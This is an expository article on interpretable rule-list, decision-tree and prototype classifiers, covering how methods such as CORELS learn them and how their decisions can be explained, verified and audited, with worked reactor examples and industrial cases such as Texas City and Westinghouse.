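# Interpretable rule-based and prototype-based classifiers and their auditability in safety-critical control

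## What it means to check a classifier's decisions

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam". Engineers rarely write classifiers by hand. They give a learning algorithm past cases, each with a label (the class that somebody judged correct for it), and the algorithm produces a function that fits those cases. If that function is a large neural network, it has millions of numerical weights, and nobody can work out by reading them how it gets from an input to an answer.

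Rule-based classifiers decide by a series of if-then tests. Prototype-based classifiers compare a new case with stored examples and give it the class of those it most resembles. A person can in principle follow how either kind reaches a decision, which is why researchers keep proposing them for places where a wrong answer can hurt someone, such as chemical plants and hospitals. But "checking" a classifier can mean at least four different things, and a system can pass one check and fail another.

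### Rules, trees and prototypes

Consider an invented chemical reactor. Sensors report its coolant flow in litres per minute, its temperature and its pressure, and a classifier sorts each state into "shut down", "throttle" or "continue":

1. If coolant flow is under 20 l/min, shut down.
2. Else if temperature is over 180 °C and pressure is over 9 bar, shut down.
3. Else if temperature is over 200 °C, throttle.
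4. Else continue.

This is a rule list (also called a decision list), an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule whose condition holds determines the output. Rule 4 has no condition, which guarantees that every input gets an answer. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* calls such an entry the default rule.

In a state of 210 °C, 9.5 bar and 30 l/min, the flow is above 20, so rule 1 does not fire. The temperature is over 180 and the pressure is over 9, so rule 2 fires and the answer is "shut down". The temperature is also over 200, so the condition of rule 3 holds, but rule 3 has no effect because rule 2 fired first.

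The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's output changes from one class to another. At 9.5 bar and 30 l/min, the boundary is at 180 °C, so the reactor continues at 180.0 °C and shuts down at 180.1 °C. At 8 bar, the boundary moves to 200 °C, above which the classifier chooses "throttle". Each piece of the boundary is a threshold on a single sensor, so a person could draw the whole boundary by hand.

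A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the input that ends in a leaf holding a class or an action. The reactor's logic fits in a tree with five leaves. If the flow is under 20, the reactor shuts down. Otherwise, the tree tests whether the pressure is over 9 bar. If it is, the reactor shuts down above 180 °C and continues below that temperature. If not, the reactor throttles above 200 °C and continues below that temperature. Each input follows exactly one path through a tree, as Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) note in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, whereas the conditions in a rule list may overlap.

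That overlap makes rule lists compact. According to *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (2024), any tree of depth *d* translates into a rule list whose conditions have at most *d* parts, but not every such list translates into a tree of depth *d*. For example, no condition in the reactor's list has more than two parts, but any tree must test flow, pressure and temperature to reach "throttle".

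A prototype is a stored example, or a point learned to stand for examples, with which a classifier compares new inputs. The simplest scheme is nearest neighbour, which Langley and Simon (1995) describe in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*. It gives a new case the class of the closest stored case. Suppose the reactor's memory holds two runs at normal flow, one at 190 °C and 9.5 bar with the label "shut down", the other at 170 °C and 8.5 bar with the label "continue". A new state arrives at 182 °C and 8.6 bar. Its straight-line distance is about 8 from the first run and 12 from the second, so the answer is "shut down". If pressure is recorded in kilopascals instead, every pressure value is multiplied by 100, the distances become about 90 and 16, and the answer changes to "continue". The stored runs are easy to read, but the distance measure is just as much part of the classifier's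 logic and is easier to overlook.

### When the classes are actions

The reactor's classifier is a controller because its classes are actions. The sensors measure the state, the list gives an action, the plant changes, and the cycle repeats. A controller's policy is the function that chooses an action in each state. When Langley and Simon were writing, most learning methods handled only classification or prediction. They did not think this a severe restriction, because one can usually break control or planning into a sequence of steps that each involve a simple classification.

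Using predictions to choose actions introduces a new kind of error. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which presents the rule-learning algorithm CORELS, warns that its lists are only predictive and unfit for policy-making, because they are not causal models and leave out the costs of true and false positives (correct and false alarms) and of gathering information. Suppose the reactor's old logs show that runs above 200 °C nearly always ended well, because operators throttled them by hand. A classifier that learns from those logs which runs end well will rate hot runs as safe. This prediction is correct for the old plant but dangerous in a plant where the classifier has replaced the operators. More generally, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that actions influenced by a model can alter its environment and invalidate its later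 predictions.

### Why nobody can read rule 3 alone

Rule 3 fires only when none of the rules before it applies, so a temperature over 200 °C does not always lead to throttling, as in the earlier example of 210 °C and 9.5 bar. To find exactly when rule 3 fires, an auditor has to combine its condition with the negations of the earlier rules' conditions.

- Rule 1 must fail, so the flow is at least 20 l/min.
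- Rule 2 must fail, so either the temperature is at most 180 °C or the pressure is at most 9 bar.
- Rule 3 must hold, so the temperature is over 200 °C. That excludes "at most 180", which leaves pressure at most 9 bar.

The true condition of rule 3 is therefore flow at least 20, pressure at most 9 and temperature over 200. The printed rule shows one of these three facts. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) give the general form in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*. With *C*ₖ for the condition of rule *k*, that rule fires exactly when

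¬*C*₁ ∧ ¬*C*₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬*C*ₖ₋₁ ∧ *C*ₖ

that is, when every earlier condition fails and its own holds. Edits travel down the list in the same way. An engineer who raises the pressure limit in rule 2 from 9 to 10 bar has also changed rule 3, without touching it: at 210 °C and 9.5 bar the reactor would now throttle.

Researchers disagree about how much the order of rules in a decision list matters to someone reading it. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) calls a list's decision process completely transparent and says the linear order helps the reader. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) disagrees because a reader must understand how the rules relate as well as what each contains, and the explanation of a single answer has to include every rule before the one that fired. Much of the disagreement is about length. Most people can keep track of three earlier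 rules that didn't apply, but the longest list in Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's experiments had 2,055 rules.

Dropping the order does not solve the reader's problem either. Rules 2 and 3 would then both fire at 210 °C and 9.5 bar and give different answers, so someone would have to add a way to break ties. Siala and colleagues found that well-known tools for learning unordered rules produce such conflicts, as well as redundant conditions.

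### Reading the logic

Reading a classifier's logic means going through all of it and understanding how it turns inputs into answers. Lipton proposed a strict test: a person should be able to take in the entire model at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses much the same test, while acknowledging that "interpretability" remains ill-defined. Using rules or a tree does not guarantee that a model passes, and Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The inputs also have to mean something to the reader, who can understand "temperature over 200 °C" but probably not a threshold on a weighted blend of twelve signals.

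Reading a classifier's rules can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Someone who knows reactors may notice that no rule in the example responds to pressure alone, so at 150 °C and normal flow the plant continues whether the pressure is 13 bar or 30. Noticing this takes knowledge of reactors, and Langley and Simon cautioned in 1995 that domain experts do not necessarily find logical rules easier to understand than other forms, though in some domains they do. They wrote that many researchers shared this view, "but certainly not everyone", and cited no experiment for it.

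One of their own cases shows that readability doesn't guarantee a classifier will keep working. A Slovenian steel works used a decision tree, learned from an expert chemist's decisions, to judge the emulsion that cools and lubricates its rolling mill. When the plant changed the emulsion and its supplier, the tree stopped performing satisfactorily, though it was as easy to read as before. Attempts to adapt it by hand failed. The developers collected new examples of the chemist's decisions, but got a working tree only after they and the chemist had devised a new set of input attributes.

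A reader also cannot see where a threshold came from. If the people who labelled the reactor's training runs wrote "continue" on runs that operators should have throttled, the classifier might learn a limit of 200 °C when the correct limit is 190 °C. Someone reading the rule would find either limit equally reasonable.

### Explaining one decision

An explanation gives the reasons for only one answer to one input. Producing it requires the recorded input and the exact classifier that gave the answer. The article *Decision trees* gives the usual form of an explanation, "decision *D* was made because condition *C* was fulfilled". In a tree, the path to the leaf supplies a correct *C*, but in a rule list, the condition of the rule that fired may not be a correct *C*.

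An explanation of a decision should give a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about the input that fixes the decision whatever the remaining facts are. At 210 °C, 8 bar and 30 l/min, the reactor throttles, and a sufficient reason needs all three readings. A temperature over 200 °C is not enough, because the same temperature at 9.5 bar leads to a shutdown. For the earlier state at 9.5 bar, temperature and pressure are enough, because a low flow would also have shut the reactor down, by rule 1.

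Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, measured how many unneeded facts explanations made by hand contain. For each answer from a rule list, they took the conditions of the rule that fired, plus the first failing condition of each earlier rule, and had a program remove every fact that the answer did not depend on. On the worst datasets, the program removed about half the facts on average. For decision-tree paths, the figure reached about 60% with one learning tool and more with another. They conclude that even so-called interpretable models need algorithms to explain them. Their standard is demanding, since it counts an explanation as deficient if it contains any unneeded fact. Unneeded facts waste attention but leave the explanation true. It is worse for an engineer to act on an explanation that only repeats the fired rule, because that explanation can be false.

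Even a perfect explanation covers only the inputs that share its facts. And it takes the readings as given. If the thermometer has stuck at 150 °C, "continue, because the temperature is 150 and the flow is normal" is a faithful account of a bad decision. (Explanations that a separate method constructs afterwards for an opaque model may not even match the model.)

### Verifying a property

Verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. It requires exact descriptions of the classifier, the property and the set of inputs. For the reactor, one useful property might be that the decision is never "continue" above 200 °C. If the temperature is above 200 and the flow is under 20, rule 1 shuts the reactor down. If the flow is at least 20 and the pressure is over 9, rule 2 shuts it down, because any temperature over 200 is also over 180. In the only remaining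 case, where the flow is at least 20 and the pressure is at most 9, rule 3 throttles the reactor. These cases cover every state above 200 °C, including those that were never tested.

Another property to check is that the reactor always shuts down above 12 bar. It continues running at 150 °C, 13 bar and 30 l/min, and this one counterexample is enough to show that the property is false.

Longer lists need a computer, and in theory some could take it too long to check. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a rule list ever outputs a given class is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every list. They showed that any logic puzzle made of demands of the form "at least one of these must hold" can be written as a rule list. Each demand becomes a rule that outputs "no" when the demand fails, and a default rule at the end outputs "yes". The list can output "yes" exactly when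 the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for all lists would also solve all such puzzles quickly. The same question is trivial for a tree, since one only has to look for a leaf with that class.

The task has proved easier in practice. In the same paper, a solver found every minimal explanation for every case in 72 datasets, processing 360 learned lists of 6 to 2,055 rules, each within 30 minutes. However, the experiments treated all data as categorical, and a reactor's sensors produce continuous values, so the result does not directly carry over to control.

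A proof about the reactor list covers only the list's outputs. Proving that throttling will cool the reactor also requires a model of the plant. A proof cannot establish that "never continue above 200 °C" is the right requirement, or that the thermometer works.

### Auditing the system

In an audit, people check a system's logic, data and records against stated requirements. An audit is the broadest of the four and the only one that covers the equipment. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in *Control systems* that a safety-related system includes every element a safety function needs, including utilities. For the reactor, that means the flow meter, the valves and the power supply as well as the four rules. An auditor therefore needs maintenance records, the labelled training data, and a written specification to compare them with.

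The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people, shows that inspecting the logic alone would miss faulty inputs. Operators were restarting a unit and overfilled a distillation tower. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the liquid reached 30 metres, fifteen times its normal level, while the transmitter showed a safe 2.64 metres and falling. A correct rule such as "if the level is over 3 metres, shut down" would have kept the unit running if it relied on that transmitter. Records could have exposed the problem. Oil & Gas Journal reported in *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005) that, in the investigators' view, the unit should not have been started because its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. The faulty sensor was only part of the problem. In *U.S. Chemical Safety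 Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the board blamed failings throughout the corporation.

A sensor can also work correctly and still measure the wrong thing. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the reading up, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm was specified to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted it to detect that there was no water.

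Specification faults may well be the most common kind. HSE analysed 34 control-system incidents and, according to the summary in FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE reprinted it unchanged in *Out of control* (2003) and said its findings were still valid. If the proportions are similar for learned controllers, an audit that only compares a system with its specification will miss the largest group of faults. In the reactor example, an auditor whose specification doesn't cover pressure alone would pass the list, and the plant would keep running at 150 °C and 30 bar.

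## How rule lists are learned from data

Suppose the example reactor has logs of 1,000 past runs, each with its flow, temperature, pressure and a label, "shut down" or "continue" (we omit "throttle" to keep the arithmetic simple). Most algorithms for learning rule lists turn the measurements into yes/no conditions, collect candidate conditions, and then choose and order some of them. Researchers have worked mostly on the last step, but the earlier steps determine which lists an algorithm can find.

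### From measurements to candidate conditions

A threshold on a continuous measurement such as temperature could go at any value, so someone has to choose a few. In *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) cut each continuous measurement at four equally spaced quantiles, which split the records into five groups of about the same size. Each threshold *t* gives two conditions, "at least *t*" and "under *t*".

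Cutting numeric features at quantiles is a reasonable default for prediction but risky for a reactor. A plant's safety limits usually lie in ranges with little data, because operators try to avoid those ranges, and quantiles place few cuts there. For example, if the cuts are at quintiles and four-fifths of the logged runs stayed below 174 °C, the highest cut falls at 174 °C, and the learner can't use "temperature over 180 °C" in any rule.

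People can also set the cuts by hand. The developers of CORELS, the rule-learning algorithm, tested it on records of about 6,900 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. The data came with three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The developers replaced these with finer bands for young people, without which the learned lists could not have included a rule about men aged 18 to 20.

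The next step, mining, combines yes/no features into candidate conditions. In the Florida data, 13 features gave about 122 candidates, each made of one or two features. The limit of two keeps the search small, but a hazard that depends on three readings together can enter the list only indirectly, through earlier rules that filter out the other cases. Mining also drops conditions that hold for very few records or for nearly all of them.

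### Growing a list one step at a time

The classic methods are greedy, meaning they make whatever choice looks best at each step. CART (Classification and Regression Trees, 1984) and C4.5 (1993) both grow decision trees. CART picks the test that leaves the least mixed branches, measured by the chance that two records drawn at random from a branch have different labels. It splits the data on that test and repeats the process in each branch. C4.5 does the same with a measure from information theory. RIPPER (1995) builds rules instead of a tree. It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers almost only one class, prunes the conditions that don't help on held-out records, removes the records the rule covers, and starts on the next rule. At the end, it tries to improve each rule.

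A greedy learner can miss an accurate rule list when no single test looks useful by itself. Suppose a reactor with two valves gets into trouble exactly when one is open and the other shut, and the logs cover the four combinations equally. Splitting on either valve leaves half the runs in trouble on each side, so the learner has no reason to choose either test. Yet two rules and a default would classify every run correctly: if both valves are open, continue; else if both are shut, continue; else shut down.

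Greedy methods often do well on real data, but they don't measure how much better another list could have been. Finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset, and for decades this discouraged researchers from trying.

### How CORELS searches for the best list

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* starts by defining "best". For a list *d* with *K* rules, not counting the default, CORELS minimises

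*R*(*d*) = *ℓ*(*d*) + *λK*

where *ℓ*(*d*) is the share of training records that the list gets wrong and *λ* is a penalty per rule. At *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove more than 1% of errors to pay for itself, which is ten runs out of 1,000. The search doesn't choose the class after each condition. It is always the majority class among the records that reach that rule and satisfy it.

Scoring every list is impractical. With 100 candidates and at most five rules per list, there are about 9.1 billion ordered lists. CORELS uses branch-and-bound, a standard technique that builds solutions piece by piece and abandons a partial solution once no completion of it can beat the best solution found so far. In CORELS, a partial solution is a prefix, the opening rules of a list without its default.

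The method works because the first matching rule decides. Once a prefix has captured a record and classified it wrongly, no later rule can repair the mistake. Later rules can only add errors of their own, and each costs another *λ*. The best that can happen is that the default rule gets every remaining record right. So every list that begins with a given prefix scores at least

*b* = (errors the prefix has already made) / (number of records) + *λK*

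With the 1,000 runs and *λ* = 0.01, a prefix of three rules that misclassifies 40 of the runs it captures has a bound of 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07. If CORELS has already found a list that scores 0.065, such as two rules with 45 errors, it discards the prefix and every list that starts with it. With 100 candidate rules, that removes 97 lists with one more rule, 9,312 with two more, and so on. One of the discarded lists might have made only 40 errors, fewer than the 45 of the list CORELS keeps, but it would still score worse because each rule adds as much to the score as ten errors.

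CORELS may also score a prefix without extending it. If the same three rules made 30 errors, their bound would be 0.06, so the list they form might be the new best. Any fourth rule would raise the bound to at least 0.07, so CORELS would not extend the prefix.

Several other shortcuts matter in practice:

- Prefixes with the same conditions in a different order capture the same records, so CORELS keeps only the order with the lowest bound. With 1,000 candidates and ten rules, this cuts the worst-case count by a factor of about 360,000. Without it, the developers could not solve most problems of reasonable size.
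- If several records satisfy exactly the same candidate conditions but have different labels, every list must get some of them wrong. CORELS adds those unavoidable errors to the bound.
- Every rule in a best list must correctly classify at least a share *λ* of the records. Otherwise deleting it would save more than it cost. This is why mining can drop rarer conditions without losing the best list.

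CORELS stops searching once it has scored or ruled out every possible list. The completed search is a certificate of optimality, a proof that no list scores lower than the one returned. The developers timed the search on New York police records of people stopped and searched, using 46 candidate conditions to predict who carried a weapon. The times below are averages over ten training sets.

| *λ* | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, with proof |
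|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 s | 0.61 s |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 s | 70 s |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 s | 1,600 s |

CORELS spends nearly all its running time proving that its rule list is optimal. At *λ* = 0.01, it found the best list within a hundredth of a second, then took over a minute to prove that no other list was better.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate proves only that no list built from these candidates has a lower *R* on these training records at this *λ*.

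The proof of optimality doesn't extend to new data. On the Florida records, the developers trained on nine-tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. The optimal lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. CART, C4.5, RIPPER and more opaque methods such as random forests (large collections of trees that vote) were not statistically significantly different in accuracy. Neither was COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used by American courts, which needs answers to more than 130 questions and was right 66.0% of the time. Proving optimality therefore brought no significant gain in accuracy here. But when a certified list is wrong one time in three, the proof rules out one explanation, that a better search would have found a better short list from the same conditions.

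The certificate also does not cover the choice of thresholds. If "over 180 °C" was not among the candidate conditions, CORELS will certify the best list without it. The omission may raise the count of unavoidable errors, because the learner cannot distinguish runs at 176 °C and 186 °C even if operators labelled them differently. An auditor who finds that count high should suspect that the conditions are too coarse or that a sensor is missing.

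For a plant, the most serious gap comes from the objective. Suppose a rare fault caused eight dangerous runs among the 1,000, and one condition picks out exactly those eight. At *λ* = 0.01, no optimal list can contain that condition as a rule, because removing it adds at most 0.008 to the error and cuts the length penalty by 0.01. The certificate would then prove that ignoring the hazard is optimal. *R* adds to the problem by counting a missed shutdown and a false alarm as equally bad. An engineer can lower *λ*, which makes the search and the list longer, or give rare cases more weight. The CORELS experiments on police data, where only 3% to 5% of searches found a weapon, used a similar correction, resampling the training records to reduce the imbalance.

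### Lists that give probabilities

Bayesian Rule Lists, which Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2015 and tried out on predicting strokes, treat the choice of a list as a question of probability. Before seeing the data, the user states how many rules a list should have and how many conditions each rule should contain. This gives every possible list a prior probability, highest for lists near the stated size. The data then change those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

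P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list)

The data are more probable under a list whose rules separate the classes well. For example, suppose a rule captures ten runs and every shutdown rate is equally likely beforehand. If nine of the runs ended in a shutdown, the rule contributes a factor of 9!·1!/11!, or 1 in 110, to the probability of the data. If only five did, the factor is 5!·5!/11!, or 1 in 2,772. The rule with nine shutdowns therefore makes its list about 25 times more probable, other things being equal. The rule also provides a risk estimate instead of only a class. For nine shutdowns in ten runs, the estimate is 10/12, or 83%, which is slightly closer to one half than the observed rate because there are few runs.

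There are far too many lists to compute all these probabilities, so the algorithm samples lists by making random changes. At each step, it adds, removes or moves a condition. It usually keeps the change if the new list is more probable and sometimes keeps it even if not, which helps it escape lists that no single change would improve. If it runs long enough, it visits each list roughly in proportion to the list's probability. It can therefore find several lists with similar probabilities, whereas CORELS returns just one. But a finite run can't rule out a much better list that remains unvisited, which is the main criticism of the Bayesian methods in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*.

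Falling rule lists, introduced by Fulton Wang and Rudin in 2015, require the estimated risk to decrease down the list. A falling list for the reactor might give a 90% risk of an upset if the flow is low, else 60% if temperature and pressure are both high, else 20% if the temperature alone is high, else 2%. An operator with little time can read only the top of the list, since everything further down is less urgent. An ordinary list may put the most dangerous group in the seventh rule. The constraint makes learning harder, because the argument that every rule must cover a minimum share of records no longer holds. In 2018 Chaofan Chen and Rudin published a search for falling lists with its own bounds. The decreasing order is guaranteed only on the training data, and the risks may be in a different order on new data.

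### Learning from a sample

CORELS slows down when there are millions of records. SamRuLe, the algorithm of Pellegrina and Vandin, draws a random sample, runs CORELS on it, and proves how far the result can be from the best list for the full data. With a probability the user picks, such as 95%,

loss of the list found ≤ loss of the best list + *ε* · max(loss of the best list, *θ*)

where "loss" is CORELS's *R*, and *ε* and *θ* set the tolerance. With *ε* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.02, if the best list has a loss of 0.01, SamRuLe's has at most 0.02. If the best list has a loss of 0.20, the guarantee allows 0.30, which is not much comfort.

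The required sample size depends on the tolerance, the number of features and the permitted length of the list, but not on the number of records in the full dataset. Because relatively few short lists are possible, one is unlikely to fit a moderate sample by luck, so a list that does well on the sample probably does well on the full dataset. For 175 yes/no features, up to four rules of one condition each, and the tolerances above, the formula gives a sample of about 41,000 records, whether the full dataset has three million or three billion.

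In experiments, SamRuLe ran up to about 100 times faster than CORELS did on the full data, and the lists it found were much closer to the best than the guarantee requires. Six of the eight datasets were smaller ones copied 100 or 200 times to make them large. The copying is a fair way to measure running time, since it leaves every list's loss unchanged. But one of the six, the dataset with 175 features, originally had 32,561 records, fewer than the 41,000 in the sample, so a user with the original data would have gained nothing by sampling at that tolerance.

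### Fuzzy rules and single patterns

More recent work tries other ways around the difficulty of the search. In *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) train rules like neural networks, by adjusting numerical weights in small steps that reduce the error. Choosing a condition is all-or-nothing, so it can't be adjusted in small steps. They therefore let all the conditions contribute early in training and gradually narrow the selection until only one remains in each position in a rule. The user sets the maximum number of rules and conditions in advance.

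The rules' conditions are fuzzy, so a temperature is "low", "medium" or "high" to a degree between 0 and 1. These degrees are based on percentiles of the data. If 20% of runs were below 160 °C, 40% below 170 °C and 60% below 180 °C, then "high" rises from 0 at 170 °C to 1 at 180 °C, while "medium" stays at 1 until 175 °C and falls to 0 at 180 °C. A rule's strength is the product of its conditions' degrees and a learned weight. In the basic version, the strongest rule determines the predicted class.

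These rules read naturally. One rule learned from medical data predicts diabetes "IF Glucose Level IS High". But the rules don't state the decision boundary, so an auditor has to calculate it. Suppose two rules have equal weights, "temperature high and pressure high: shut down" and "temperature medium: continue". They tie at about 176.7 °C if the pressure is fully "high", and at 178 °C if it is "high" only to degree 0.5. An auditor also has to check the definitions. As printed in the paper's appendix, the formula for "high" drops to 0 above the 80th percentile, so the hottest runs would not count as "high". This is probably a misprint, but for a reactor someone would have to read the code to be sure.

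On 40 standard datasets, with 80 to 19,020 records each, the average results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| RRL (another gradient-trained method) | 82.3% | 100 |
| CART | 80.7% | 40 |
| Fuzzy rules that add up their votes | 78.0% | 32 |
| Fuzzy rules, strongest decides | 76.9% | 14 |
| C4.5 | 76.9% | 132 |
| Fuzzy rules from a genetic search | 70.5% | 7 |

In the results table, CART, a method from 1984, is almost four points more accurate than the compact fuzzy rules, so the abstract's claim of better performance than other explainable classifiers doesn't hold for accuracy. The fuzzy method's advantage is that it uses about a third as many rules as CART, with two conditions each instead of nearly six. Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from limiting the classifier to a few short rules. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues suspect the coarse "low, medium, high" scale instead,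 but in their own check, a neural network that received only those fuzzy degrees reached 83.3%, slightly more than one with the raw measurements.

*Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (Hong and Chen, 2026) returns to exact search but looks for one rule instead of a list. A rule's score is the number of records it covers minus *w* times the number it gets wrong, with *w* = 10 by default. A rule that covers 60 patients and misclassifies two of them scores 40, less than a rule that covers 45 without a mistake. The method suits problems with a single hidden cause, such as one failing component. The rule would not work as a controller by itself, because it doesn't specify what to do in cases it doesn't cover.

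One method uses a general-purpose optimiser and lets experts restrict which kinds of feature each condition may use. On a heart-disease dataset, requiring a categorical condition followed by a numerical one cut the running time from 1,232 seconds to 23, with the same score. Unrestricted runs did not always finish. On a set of German credit records, the search over all features stopped at a score of 31, while a restricted search found a rule scoring 45 that was also among the wider search's options. If the method reaches its time limit, it returns the best rule found so far without proof that it is optimal, and the rule looks no different from one proven optimal. The largest dataset in these experiments had 1,000 records.

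### Many lists can fit equally well

If none of the reactor's logged runs had a pressure between 8.6 and 9.4 bar, the conditions "over 8.7", "over 9" and "over 9.3" would all classify those runs the same way, so the data would provide no basis for choosing among them. CART would set the limit at the midpoint of the gap, 9 bar.

Whole rules can also change with the training data. In the Florida experiments at *λ* = 0.005, CORELS learned essentially the same three rules from seven of the ten training sets: predict a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. From the other three sets, it learned a fourth rule as well, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. CORELS certified all ten lists as optimal for their training data, yet the prediction for a 24-year-old with two priors depended on which tenth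 of the records was left out of training. Smaller values of *λ* allowed longer lists and made them less stable. When the developers restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it found the same list all ten times.

CORELS does not report ties between lists. It replaces its best list only if a new one scores strictly lower, and it discards any prefix whose bound equals the best score so far. It can therefore discard a list with the same score and quite different conditions without showing it to the user. Researchers call the set of almost-optimal models the Rashomon set, and some now try to list all of it so that people can choose a model on grounds the training data don't contain.

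### Conditions that a decision does not need

Even the best list or tree can contain decisions that don't depend on every test leading to them. In the earlier reactor tree with all three actions, a reading of 150 °C, 9.5 bar and 30 l/min follows the path "flow at least 20", "pressure over 9" and "temperature at most 180" to "continue". But at 150 °C the low-pressure branch also leads to "continue". Flow and temperature are therefore a sufficient reason for the decision, and the pressure test is on the path only because it had to appear somewhere in the tree.

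*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), by Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva, examines decision-tree paths that include conditions not needed for the prediction. They proved that for some functions every possible tree has paths with arbitrarily many unneeded conditions, so a better learning algorithm can't always remove them. They also found paths with unneeded conditions in many published trees.

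For a tree, a computer can remove the unneeded facts in negligible time, which grows roughly with the number of facts times the size of the tree. It starts with all the facts on the path and tries dropping them one at a time, leaving a fact out only if the remaining facts still rule out every leaf with a different answer. In the reactor example, dropping the flow reading makes the low-flow leaf reachable, so flow has to stay. Dropping the temperature makes a high-pressure shutdown possible, so temperature has to stay too. The pressure can go, because flow rules out one of the leaves with a different answer and temperature rules out the other two. The result contains no unneeded fact, but dropping facts in a different order may give a shorter reason. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard even for trees.

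Sufficient reasons are harder to find for rule lists. If a list gives the same answer to every input, a sufficient reason with no unneeded facts is empty. A method that quickly found such reasons for every list would therefore also determine whether a list ever gives a different answer, which Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had shown to be NP-complete. Such a method almost certainly does not exist, although their solver handled the lists they tried.

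Some lists avoid most of the difficulty through their form. In the three-rule Florida list, every rule before the default predicts "yes". The condition of the rule that fired is therefore enough to explain a "yes", because any earlier rule would have given the same answer. Someone with five priors, for example, gets "yes" whatever their age and sex. Many of the lists that CORELS learned have this form, although its objective does not require it. Explaining a "no" still takes some work, because the explanation must show that none of the three rules applies. For a woman of 40 with one prior offence, the single prior rules out two of them, and either her age or her sex rules out the third, so the list supports two explanations equally well.

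## Learned rules in process control

Factories were using learned rules more than thirty years before CORELS appeared. One of the earliest cases comes from Westinghouse, an American company that made fuel for nuclear power plants by turning uranium hexafluoride gas into uranium dioxide pellets. Experts could not predict which batches of pellets would be bad. Statistical methods helped only partly, because the factors that affect quality interact. For example, a pressing force that suits a coarse powder might ruin a fine one.

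Langley and Simon describe how William Leech collected records of good and bad batches, along with their manufacturing settings and powder characteristics, and ran them through a tree-learning program. He then turned the tree into rules that predicted pellet quality. Some conditions in the rules were powder qualities that depend on earlier production steps, so he learned a second layer of rules to predict them. For example, a top-level rule might predict good pellets when free-flowing powder is pressed at moderate force, and a lower-level rule would identify the settings that make powder flow freely. Developers call this layering structured induction. Each layer has its own training data and a person can read it separately, but a mistake in a lower layer also affects the layers above.

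Leech showed the rules to experienced process engineers, and the plant's technicians started using them only after the engineers found them acceptable. As new data arrived, he repeated the induction and got more accurate rules. Langley and Simon report higher throughput, a higher yield of pellets, smaller inventories, and over ten million dollars a year in extra business as of 1984. Extra business is not the same as profit, and they don't explain how anyone separated the effect of the rules from other changes at the plant.

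The rules predicted quality but did not prescribe settings, so a technician had to find a rule that ended in "good" and adjust the process until its conditions held. As with the reactor's logs, this is risky if the rules are not causal. If operators had slowed the press only when the powder already looked poor, the rules might link slow pressing with bad pellets, and a technician who then avoided slow pressing would make the bad batches worse.

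### A control loop that learns new rules

A Westinghouse patent application automates the whole procedure, including the working backwards. The system that Leech and Dean (1987), in *Method and apparatus for automated rule based process control with feedback*, describe starts from rules that a designer writes or that a program learns from historical data. It then runs in a loop:

1. **Sample.** Sensors record the variables that the plant can control, such as temperature and flow, and the result, such as yield.
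2. **Test.** A computer follows the current decision tree with these readings and compares the predicted result with the actual one.
3. **Induce new rules.** If the predictions have failed, the program learns a new tree from the old and new samples. The designer decides whether one wrong prediction is enough or whether the error must pass some threshold.
4. **Change the settings.** The program selects rules that promise at least the current yield, discards any that break the plant's constraints, chooses among the rest, and moves the valves.

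Suppose the example reactor runs at 165 °C and 28 l/min with a medium yield. Its tree has two rules for a high yield, "temperature over 170 °C and flow over 25 l/min" and "temperature over 185 °C". If the plant allows at most 180 °C, the program discards the second rule and raises the temperature to just over 170 °C to satisfy the first. If the yield is still medium at 172 °C, the new sample contradicts the rule, and the program may learn another tree.

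The constraint check is the easiest part of this design to audit. It applies to every rule the system learns, so an engineer can verify it once without rereading each new tree. But it limits only the settings, so a permitted coolant valve position can still lead to a forbidden temperature.

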